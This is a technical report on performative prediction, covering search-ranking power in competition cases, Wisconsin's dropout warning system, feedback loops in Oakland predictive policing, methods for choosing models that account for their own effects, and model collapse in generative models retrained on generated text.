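Competition authorities usually start by defining a market and estimating a firm's share of it, which is difficult for a platform that serves several groups and charges some of them nothing. Using performative power, authorities can start with the effect of the firm's conduct instead. In Google's case, they would need to know how many of a rival's visitors the company could redirect.

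Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a hypothetical rival. Suppose it gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those come when it is one of the top two results. The experiment suggests that Google can remove up to 66% of the clicks on the first result. They reduce this by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect on the second result. Google could then redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic:

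0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

The 80% is plausible, since Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Google supplied up to 82% of incoming traffic to comparison shopping services in the European Economic Area in 2012. The 70% is only an assumption. The 66% also includes the effect of advertisements, while the case concerned Google's shopping boxes and the demotion of its rivals. Using the 53% for boxes and a one-place demotion gives about 24%. But Google often moved rivals down by more than one place, which would increase the effect.

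This calculation shows how an authority could use such an experiment, but it does not estimate any particular company's losses. A large effect also does not prove that a firm broke the law, because every search engine has to rank something first. An authority would still have to show that the firm used its power to harm competition.

### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Predictions usually affect graduation less directly than they affect clicks. By 2015, more than half of American public schools used an early warning system to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether one of these systems had changed who graduated.

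Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. At the start of each school year, the system estimated each public middle school pupil's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 features and sorted pupils into risk categories. High school counsellors used these categories mainly to decide which new pupils to look at first.

The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high risk. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design at the cutoffs between risk categories to find out whether the labels themselves affected graduation.

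In one study, moving a pupil into a higher-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the effect could be substantial or zero. The data covered more than 200,000 pupils, but the design relies mainly on those near a cutoff. By a common rule of thumb, the researchers would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cutoff to reliably detect a true effect of 5 points.

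The estimate also does not show how well the system worked as a whole, because pupils on both sides of a cutoff had scores. If a counsellor with limited time helped a pupil just inside the high-risk category instead of one just outside it, the second pupil's loss would add to the estimated benefit. The French job-placement trial found this kind of displacement among job seekers.

Any benefit from the labels would have made the system look less accurate by raising the graduation rate of the high-risk group. If the labels had raised that rate by 5 points, about 65% of the group would have graduated without them. The gap between the two groups is 27 points, so predictions that fulfilled themselves in this way can't explain the system's accuracy.

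### Why an accurate system may change little

A score can help a pupil only if someone looks at it, acts on it, and chooses help that works. Suppose two thirds of schools look at the scores, half of the high-risk pupils at those schools get extra help, and the help raises their chance of graduating by 15 percentage points. The average benefit for high-risk pupils across all schools is then only 5 points, even with perfect predictions.

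About two thirds of Wisconsin's districts regularly used the online portal that displayed the scores. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, it did not prescribe how schools should help them or systematically record what the schools did. Researchers therefore can't tell whether pupils got too little help or help that didn't work. Low use of the portal doesn't seem to explain the result, because the confidence interval still included zero when Perdomo and colleagues looked only at schools that actively used the system.

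They also argue that scores for individual pupils added little useful information. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among pupils at the same school, features such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. The state could have found most of the pupils who needed help from school and district characteristics.

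Individual scores were slightly more accurate, but this may not have mattered for deciding whom to help. Suppose a programme has 1,000 places and raises the chance of graduation by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. It produces about 50 extra graduates whether its pupils start with an average chance of 65% or 75%. A more accurate ranking helps only if the less accurate one gives places to pupils who are already very likely to graduate.

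This argument assumes that help works equally well for everyone below some level of risk. If it worked much better for the pupils at highest risk, individual scores would be more valuable. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. But Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in Wisconsin, predictions based on whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and would give the state a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

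Two earlier randomised trials also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial that began in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Because both trials assigned whole schools, their results would include any displacement among students at the same school. The trials were too short to determine the effect on graduation, and many schools in the federal trial struggled to implement the system.

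### Drug policing in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what would happen if Oakland police used a predictive policing algorithm to find drug crime. The algorithm came from PredPol, a company that sold such systems to police departments. It uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and assumes that one crime temporarily makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake causes aftershocks.

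Lum and Isaac compared Oakland police records with estimates of actual drug use, which they made by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

When run on the police records for each day of 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The algorithm's choices in this test had no effect on later data, so the disparity came from the existing records rather than from feedback.

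A second simulation studied feedback by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police. As the algorithm trained on these extra records, it predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that the study's feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if the records were representative at first, extra discoveries in targeted areas would make them unrepresentative. But the result does depend on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. Oakland had turned down predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

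### How patrol records run away, and how to correct them

The urn model of Ensign and colleagues explains how such feedback can continue until almost all patrols go to one area. In the earlier example with crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the process works like this on average:

1. At first, the officer visits each area on half of the days. B supplies 52.4% of the new records, which matches its share of the crime.
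2. As these records build up, the officer starts going to B on 52.4% of days.
3. B now supplies 54.8% of new records, because it has both a higher crime rate and more visits.
4. The officer's visits to B rise towards 54.8%, which raises B's share of new records again.

The correct allocation doesn't last, because the number of recorded crimes in an area depends on how often the officer visits as well as on how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues correct this by keeping each discovery with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits. If the officer goes to B on 90% of days, a discovery in B has a 10% chance of being kept and one in A has a 90% chance. This offsets the extra discoveries that come from visiting an area more often.

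| Share of visits that go to B | B's share of new records | B's share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

The correction changes only the data that go into the algorithm, so a police department could use it without knowing how the algorithm works. But when 90% of visits go to B, it keeps only about 17% of all discoveries, so the allocation takes longer to recover. It also can't help if the officer never visits A, because there are no discoveries from A to keep.

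Crimes that residents report can enter the records no matter where the officer goes, so Ensign and colleagues correct only the discoveries and count reports from both areas in full. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives B 53.6% of visits in the long run even without the correction, instead of 100%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much there is, but they cite considerable evidence that real reporting is uneven.

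"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests a correction for these loops on data from Oakland. In the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area. When the urn model was updated only with incidents that patrols discovered, the uncorrected version eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected version settled near the right share. PredPol's allocation varied widely between simulated years and did not settle at the right share. With corrected data, it still fluctuated, but around that share.

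The urn model and the Oakland tests are simulations. They show that feedback can distort patrol records under certain assumptions, but they don't measure how much it has distorted them in any city. They also leave out deterrence, which would work against runaway feedback by reducing the crime left to discover in areas with more patrols.

### Changing a model for a whole population

None of these studies compared two predictive models by deploying each to a whole population. In the search experiment, each change affected one participant's search. If Google moved a website down permanently for everyone, the owner might redesign the site or buy advertisements, which could reduce the loss of traffic. In Wisconsin, the system covered the whole state, but the researchers could only compare pupils within it. The school trials assigned a warning system to entire schools but compared it with having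 no such system, not with a different model.

The medical examples provide even less evidence about the size of the effects. The accurate but harmful cancer model came from theory and simulation. Fybish and Susnjak use hospital examples to describe how readmission and mortality predictions can change outcomes, but these examples don't measure how often that happens.

An institution also can't use the measured effects to predict whether retraining will converge. It would need the sensitivity ε, which compares how far the data move with how far the model's parameters change. The search experiment measured how clicks moved when two results were swapped, but a swap could come from a tiny change in Google's parameters or a large one. The Wisconsin study measured what happened when a pupil crossed a cutoff, not when the state changed its model.

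A state could compare two ways of using predictions by randomly assigning some districts to target individual pupils and others to target whole schools. Each district would need the same budget for helping pupils, so that the comparison measured the effect of the targeting and not the amount of help. For pupils about to enter high school, the state would have to wait four years to see who graduated on time.

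## How can a model be chosen with its own effects taken into account?

Retraining only reacts to the data that each model produces. To find the performatively optimal model, an institution has to anticipate those data, because it must compare models by the losses they would have after people responded. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this usually requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when the map is very smooth, whereas retraining on a smooth map can often find a stable model quickly.

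### The two terms of the slope

To use gradient descent on the performative risk, an institution needs its slope. This has two terms, because θ affects both the loss in each case and how often each case occurs. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a formula that amounts to this:

slope of PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) × ∇log p(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

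Here ∇ is the slope with respect to θ, and p(z; θ) is the probability of case z when the institution deploys θ. The first average is the learning term, which measures how the loss on the present cases changes with θ. The second is the steering term, which measures how the loss changes because changing θ makes some cases more common and others rarer.

A bank can calculate the learning term from its current records. To calculate the steering term, it would need to know how the probability of each case changes with θ, but records from one model show only how common each case is under that model. Retraining leaves out the steering term and stops once the learning term is zero.

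In the coin example, the learning term is 2(θ − μ − εθ) and the steering term is −2εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, they have these values:

| Model θ | Learning term | Steering term | Slope of the performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

At the stable model, the records give no reason to change θ, although a higher θ would lower the performative risk. As shown earlier, the same records fit an ε of 0 or −0.25, which would make the steering term 0 or 0.133, respectively.

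### When retraining finds the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the performative risk can be concave (shaped like an upside-down bowl) even when the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges. This happens in the earlier example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), where the only stable model is the worst one.

We can adapt the coin example to show this. Suppose X is +1 for applicants whose surnames are in the first half of the alphabet and −1 for the rest. Surnames by themselves have nothing to do with repayment, so μ is 0, but the bank's forecasts strongly affect repayment, with ε = 0.75. Let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5, which keeps all forecasts between 0 and 1. The performative risk is then 1/4 − θ²/2.

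A bank that starts at θ = 0.4 and retrains will deploy 0.3, then 0.225, and so on towards 0. Its performative risk rises from 0.17 to 0.205, then 0.225, and approaches 0.25. The stable model, θ = 0, gives everyone a forecast of one half, and every other model has a lower performative risk. With θ = 0.5, the bank forecasts certain repayment for half of the alphabet and certain default for the other half. The two groups then repay at rates of 87.5% and 12.5%, and the performative risk is 0.125.

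The earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models doesn't help here, because it allows a distance of 0.75 and every permitted model is within 0.5 of the stable one.

### Trying nearby models

A bank can estimate the whole slope without separating its terms. It deploys two models, one on each side of the current model, measures the performative risk of each, and divides the difference in risk by the distance between the two models. Such methods are called derivative-free.

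In the original coin example, a bank at θ = 0.2 could deploy models with θ = 0.15 and θ = 0.25. Their performative risks are 0.20125 and 0.18125, which gives the correct slope of −0.2. The bank doesn't need to know how borrowers respond, but it would need about 600 borrowers under each model for this difference to be twice its standard error. A simple version of the method needs two such deployments per parameter for every step.

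Moving downhill on the performative risk reliably leads to the best model only if that risk is convex. Miller and colleagues give a condition for this, called mixture dominance, which compares any two models with a weighted average of them. For any fixed prediction rule, the loss on the data from the averaged model must be no higher than the average of the losses on the data from the two original models, using the same weights.

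If mixture dominance holds, the performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, where γ is the loss's strong convexity and β its joint smoothness. Above γ/(2β), convexity fails for some problems. In the coin example, this limit is 1/2, and the surname example exceeds it. If surnames mattered slightly there, with μ = 0.05, a bank that started at θ = −0.2 and reduced its performative risk in small steps would end up at −0.5, with a risk of 0.175. The best model, θ = 0.5, has a risk of 0.075.

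For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the effect is. Miller and colleagues use the example of an election forecast that discourages people from voting when it predicts a large margin. Suppose the forecast shifts the margin by an amount proportional to θ and doesn't change the random variation around it. The forecast error is then linear in θ, so its square is convex. The coin example is different because the forecasts also change how uncertain repayment is.

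Izzo and colleagues reduce the number of deployments by using more of the information from each one. Their method, performative gradient descent, calculates the learning term in the usual way. For the steering term, they assume that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution whose average depends on θ. The institution estimates this average after each deployment and compares recent estimates to see how the average changes with θ.

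The bank can do the same with repayment rates. When it moved from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2, the repayment rate for people with a steady salary rose from 70% to 75%. Dividing this rise of 0.05 by the 0.2 change in θ gives ε = 0.25, so the steering term at θ = 0.2 is −0.1. The bank can then take its next step without deploying any extra models.

This method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues consider that practical because many systems get updates every few days. A lender with a ten-parameter model that waits a year for repayments would need at least ten years to estimate the steering term.

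The size of each step also matters. If steps are too small, sampling error hides the change in the data. If they are too large, the data's response may curve between one model and the next, so a straight line through the two points gives the wrong slope.

An institution can do very badly by ignoring the steering term. In one of their simulations, a seller sets prices for five goods, and demand for each good falls as its price rises. To see the problem with a single good, suppose customers buy 100 − 10θ units at price θ. At a price of 4 they buy 60, and a seller who treats those sales as fixed will raise the price. If the seller does this repeatedly in small steps, the price reaches 10 and nobody buys anything, whereas a price of 5 would have brought in 250. In the five-good simulation, repeated gradient descent also settled on prices that earned less than the optimal ones, while the new method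 approached the optimum.

In a simulated spam filter, their method's performative loss was about 9% lower than that of repeated gradient descent. In a regression problem with a large gap between the stable and optimal models, the method reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten. The researchers chose the responses in all these simulations, and those responses fitted the method's assumptions.

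Slow reactions cause a further error. If borrowers have adjusted only halfway when the bank measures the effect of moving θ from 0 to 0.2, it sees a repayment rate of 72.5% and estimates ε as 0.125. It then calculates the optimal θ as 0.267 instead of 0.4. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) developed a version of the method for populations that adapt gradually. They proved that it converges, and in their experiments it did substantially better than earlier methods.

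### Modelling the response

The bank could instead estimate how the distribution responds to every model before choosing one. Miller and colleagues propose that it first deploy several models and use the results to fit a formula for the distribution map. It would then use the formula to calculate the best model, without any more deployments.

In the coin example, the bank can find the optimal θ after two deployments with large samples. The repayment rates under θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 give μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, from which the bank can calculate that the optimum is θ = 0.4. Miller and colleagues prove that when models shift the data by an amount proportional to θ, this approach needs much less data than general derivative-free methods.

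The savings depend on choosing the right kind of formula. Suppose repayment rates stop responding to θ once it reaches 0.2. The records from θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 are the same as before, so the bank still deploys θ = 0.4 and expects a loss of 0.17. But people with a steady salary, whom the model gives a 90% chance of repaying, still repay only 75% of the time. The loss is 0.21, higher than the 0.19 at θ = 0.2. More records from the first two models would not have revealed the mistake, although the bank would notice it soon after deploying the third.

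Lin and Zrnic (2023), as summarised by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, studied this trade-off. They showed that the chosen model is worse than the optimal one by at most the sum of two errors. The first comes from using the wrong kind of formula and does not shrink with more data. The second comes from sampling and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so four times as many cases about halves it. Methods that assume no particular formula avoid the first error, but their sampling error shrinks much more slowly. With limited data, a slightly wrong formula can therefore lead to a better model than a method that assumes almost nothing.

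### Ruling out models without deploying them

If the performative risk isn't convex and nobody knows the form of the response, an institution has to search more widely. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) treated this as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it tries.

Performative prediction gives the institution more information than a slot machine gives the gambler. After deploying θ, the bank sees a whole set of records, not just the loss, and can use them to score any other model θ′. The score is wrong only because θ′ would have produced different data, and the sensitivity ε limits how different. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, this gives an upper limit on the performative risk of a model that nobody has deployed:

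PR(θ′) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the distance between the two models, and L has the same meaning as in the earlier bounds. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, with a minus sign in place of the plus. If the lower limit for θ′ is above the known risk of some other model, θ′ can't be optimal, so the bank never needs to deploy it.

Suppose the bank in the coin example has deployed only θ = 0.2, with a performative risk of 0.19. It knows that ε is at most 0.25, and it considers all models from −0.5 to 0.5, so L is 1. With enough records to ignore sampling error, the limits are:

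| Model θ′ | Score on the records from θ = 0.2 | Limits on its performative risk | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.61 | 0.46 to 0.76 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.185 to 0.235 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.175 to 0.325 | No |

This single deployment rules out every model below 0.05, which is more than half of the range and includes all the models that would give people with a steady salary the worse forecasts. If the bank next deploys the model at 0.4 and finds a risk of 0.17, only models between about 0.27 and 0.45 remain.

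A bandit method that used only the measured loss could not rule out any untried model after one deployment. The measurement would limit how far the risk of θ′ can be from 0.19, but that limit grows with the distance between θ′ and the deployed model, so every untried model might still have a lower risk.

The bank has to know L and an upper limit on ε in advance, and the result is unreliable if it underestimates ε. If the bank assumed that ε was at most 0.05, the lower limit for θ = 0.4 would be 0.20, and the bank would rule out the optimal model.

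Jagadeesan and colleagues measured the cost of searching by the regret, which adds up how much worse each deployed model was than the optimal one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their limit on the regret after T deployments is

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d is at most the number of parameters. If people don't respond to the model, ε is zero and only the first term remains. Otherwise, the search can be very slow. With d = 10, the second term grows almost as fast as T, and halving the average regret per deployment could take about 4,000 times as many deployments.

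### When only the outcome responds

The search is much easier if predictions change outcomes but not features. The institution then needs to learn only one function, which gives the probability of the outcome for each combination of features and prediction, rather than a separate distribution for every θ. It can use this function to evaluate any new model, as in the method of Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang described earlier.

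Kim and Perdomo (2023, also summarised by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) studied how to learn this function in a form they call a performative omnipredictor. An institution can use the same omnipredictor to find the performatively optimal model in a chosen family for any loss function in a chosen collection. They proved that if the losses and models are simple enough, a simple omnipredictor exists even when people's responses are complicated.

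Suppose a school helps pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half. In one group of similar pupils, 80% graduate with help and 60% without it. If the school wants the lowest average squared error, it should predict 0.6. These pupils then get no help, the forecast matches their graduation rate, and the average squared error is 0.24. Any forecast low enough to get them help has an average squared error above 0.25. If the school wants the most graduates, it should predict less than one half so that they get help. Both choices depend on the same two graduation rates, so the school doesn't need a new experiment when it switches between these objectives.

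Like the earlier method, this one needs past predictions that varied in a useful way, so Kim and Perdomo require data from a period when the predictions were partly random.

### Detecting whether the data respond

An institution may first want to know whether its predictions affect the data. The method of Gower-Winter and colleagues, described at the start of this report, assigns predictions in a fixed pattern, swaps them at intervals, and checks whether the data change with them.

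They compared it with two standard drift detectors. One, which looks for changes in the features, often detected performative drift more reliably than their method but did not identify its cause. The other, which monitors a model's error rate, missed the drift in every test. Self-fulfilling feedback can leave a model's error unchanged or even reduce it, so an institution that checks only for falling accuracy may not notice that its model is changing people's behaviour.

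Drift also has to be detected before the deployed model becomes stable. After that, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect even if the model's effect is large. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that their method became less reliable as an ordinary model made a larger share of the predictions. If the ordinary model also caused drift, the decline was already noticeable when it made a quarter of the predictions.

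Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested the method on three real data sets to which they had added simulated performative drift. It detected nearly all but the weakest drift in data on loans and drinking water. It detected none in credit card data, because only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. No one had tested the method on a real system. Using it on one would require an institution to misclassify some cases on purpose, which the researchers acknowledge may be unethical.

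### Experimenting on people

All the methods for finding an optimal model raise the same ethical problem, because an institution can learn how people respond only by varying what happens to them. A bank that deploys θ = 0.15 and θ = 0.25 to measure a slope is charging some borrowers a different rate only to gain information. A wide search can be worse, because the bank may deploy models with unknown effects. Regret counts only the bank's prediction loss, not the harm to borrowers, so a trial that causes many defaults can have low regret if the bank predicts those defaults well.

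Institutions that don't experiment also expose people to untested models. Each round of retraining changes loan terms, and no one knows beforehand how borrowers will respond. A planned experiment at least produces better evidence. But this doesn't justify every experiment, because an institution could also keep its current model or test a new one on volunteers.

Confidence bounds can reduce the number of people exposed, because the bank doesn't have to deploy models it has already ruled out. The bank could also calculate similar bounds for a measure of harm, such as the default rate, and reject any model that might push it above a set limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest adapting existing research on constrained and safe exploration to performative prediction.

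### Optimal for whom?

Even an institution that could find the optimal model without experimenting might be wrong to use it. In the surname example, the bank halves its loss by making repayment depend on where a surname falls in the alphabet. The stable model has the highest performative risk, but it is the only one that treats both groups alike, and half of each group repays under it. Under the optimal model, people in the disfavoured group repay only 12.5% of the time, and only because of the bank's forecasts.

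One remedy is to change the objective. The bank could add to its loss 0.2 times the gap between the two groups' repayment rates. At θ = 0.5 the gap is 0.75, so the total is 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.275. At θ = 0 there is no gap and the total is 0.25, which is now the lowest of all models. The bank can still use the search methods, but it would have to check again whether the new objective is convex.

Someone still has to decide how much each outcome matters, and an institution can't include effects that it doesn't measure. For example, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a default costs the lender money but also makes the borrower poorer. Supervised learning typically leaves out the borrower's loss. They report that Liu and colleagues (2018) modelled such delayed effects and found that standard fairness rules may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than having no such rule. Requiring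 predictions to meet a fairness criterion therefore doesn't replace measuring what happens to people afterwards.

The bank could also limit how far its models may move the data. In the original coin example, suppose the bank is at θ = 0.2 and doesn't allow either group's repayment rate to change by more than two percentage points. It can then raise θ only to 0.28, which lowers the loss from 0.19 to 0.177, nearly two thirds of the improvement from the optimal model. The limit has to apply to the total change from a fixed starting point, or many small changes could add up to a large one. Such a limit would be a poor choice for a school that uses predictions to raise graduation rates, since it would restrict the benefits as well as the harms.

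A third possibility is to predict the outcome of each available action, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest for interest rates. Suppose a bank predicts that 80% of a certain kind of borrower will repay at 10% interest and 70% at 20%. If the forecast affects borrowers only through the interest rate, choosing one rate does not make either prediction false. The bank can then choose a rate by weighing its profit against the harm of default, and it has to make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a measure of accuracy.

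The bank still needs an experiment or suitable past variation to learn how similar borrowers respond to different rates. Applicants can still make the forecasts wrong by changing their features to get a better rate.

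## What happens when generative models learn from data they have influenced?

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and produces new examples from it. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one after another according to these probabilities. People publish some of this text on websites, in reports and in program code. Developers collect text from the web to train later models, so one model's output becomes part of the next model's training data.

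In performative prediction, θ is the deployed language model and D(θ) is the text that developers can collect after its release. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues note this connection in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). Like Perdomo and colleagues, they look for models that retraining leaves unchanged.

In the extreme case where all new text comes from the deployed model θ, a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. The usual loss is low when a model gives high probability to the text that occurs. With unlimited text, the model that best fits θ's output is θ itself, so every model is performatively stable, even one that writes nonsense. A model that always writes the same sentence is performatively optimal, because its output is perfectly predictable. Research on this loop therefore usually measures how well a model fits human text rather than its performative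 risk.

The framework fits loosely in other ways too. It normally assumes that one institution retrains on the response to its own model, whereas a language model's training data include text from competitors' models. Old text stays on the web, so the data depend on many earlier models, as in the stateful extension. The data also reflect the preferences of the people who choose what to publish, such as someone who asks for five drafts and posts the best one.

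### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a degenerative process called model collapse. In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, they converge to a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety. Errors build up over generations of models because samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model.

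Finite samples are enough to cause collapse. Suppose one document in a collection of 100 contains a rare expression. A model that learns all frequencies perfectly will use the expression in 1% of its documents. If it writes 100 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none contains the expression. If the next model learns only from those documents, it then gives the expression a probability of zero, and the expression can never return. The chance that the expression has vanished is 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten.

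A larger collection protects this expression but not rarer ones. An expression that occurs in one document in a million has the same 37% chance of being absent from the next million.

Averaging over many repetitions of this experiment doesn't reveal the loss. The expression vanishes in 99% of them and ends up in every document in the remaining 1%, so its average share stays at 1%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that collapse should be judged by what is likely to happen in a single sequence of models, since a developer of large language models can't average over many sequences.

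Quantities such as height also lose variety. Suppose we fit a bell curve to 10 people's heights, draw 10 new heights from the curve, then fit another curve to those, and so on. Each round multiplies the expected standard deviation by about 0.973, so 6% of it is left after 100 rounds. With 100 heights per round, 78% is left.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also errors that the first model would never have produced. When each generation's training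 data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The models in the experiment got worse, but not indefinitely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that in the 2023 version of the paper, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. One possible reason is that every generation continued passages from the original articles, so the process still drew on some human text.

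### Replacing old data or keeping them

In these examples, each model's output replaces all or most of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out original stories rose from round to round when each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed the same or fell when each learned from the originals and all the stories generated so far.

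Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement sets were as large as the accumulated ones, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tested whether models drift from their starting data, not whether they preserve the variety of human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to an outcome. In each round, the latest model generates new outcomes with fresh random noise. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's.

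| Round | Only the latest data, fixed amount | Only the latest data, growing amount | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

If each round's data replace the previous round's and the amount of data stays fixed, every round adds the same amount of new noise. If all data are kept, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.645, times the first round's.

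Keeping old data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. After 100 rounds, the developer has 100 times as much data, but the model's error is 63% higher than the first model's. With the same amount of real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its original value.

The protection was also weaker for images. In an experiment with generated faces, the error still rose slowly when all data were kept, and details such as glasses disappeared.

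### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues studied a developer who keeps a fixed set of real data and adds λ synthetic examples from the latest model for every real one. They proved that retraining returns to the best available model if it starts close enough to it and

λ × (1 + c) < 1/2

Here c is zero if the best available model matches the real data exactly. It grows with the mismatch and shrinks as the loss becomes more sharply curved around that model. Even with a perfect match, the guarantee requires less than one synthetic example for every two real ones, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the total.

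This condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human documents and a model uses it in 3%. If each later model learns from equal amounts of human text and the previous model's text, the next one will use the word in 2% of documents, and the one after that in 1.5%. The share approaches 1%, even though λ is 1, twice the limit set by the condition.

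This calculation ignores sampling error. With finite samples, the theorem guarantees only that the model stays near the best one. In experiments with an image generator, retraining on small pictures of objects and animals was stable up to λ = 1, while retraining on faces was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Training on synthetic images alone failed in every case.

The real documents in the word example pull every new model towards the same value. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, generalises this idea. He assumes that the average outcome equals what he calls the stable signal, which no model affects, plus β times the prediction. If β is 1 or more, ordinary retraining doesn't settle on a stable model. Retraining with a large enough penalty on large predictions converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however large β is.

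On a video platform, for example, the predicted viewing times could all be too short but still proportional to the videos' quality. This partly answers the earlier worry that a strong penalty leaves nothing useful in the stable model. But the proportions can be wrong if predictions influence some videos more than others. Hardt uses the same approach to explain why repeatedly training language models on mixtures of real and generated text can be stable.

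### Where the dispute stands

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error caused by synthetic data counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse. The two groups would disagree in the same way about the last column of the table above.

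Different definitions may also explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while Schaeffer and colleagues think the most widely predicted disasters are easy to avoid. They argue that many of the alarming results wrongly assume developers throw away all their old data. But they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. This loss matters most to people whose language or circumstances are uncommon in the data.

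Mathematical results on whether models collapse now depend mainly on the conditions assumed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a common fitting method can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that all data are kept, the model meets standard assumptions, and the sample size grows slowly with the number of training rounds. The paper also constructs cases where the model assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping old data only delays collapse.

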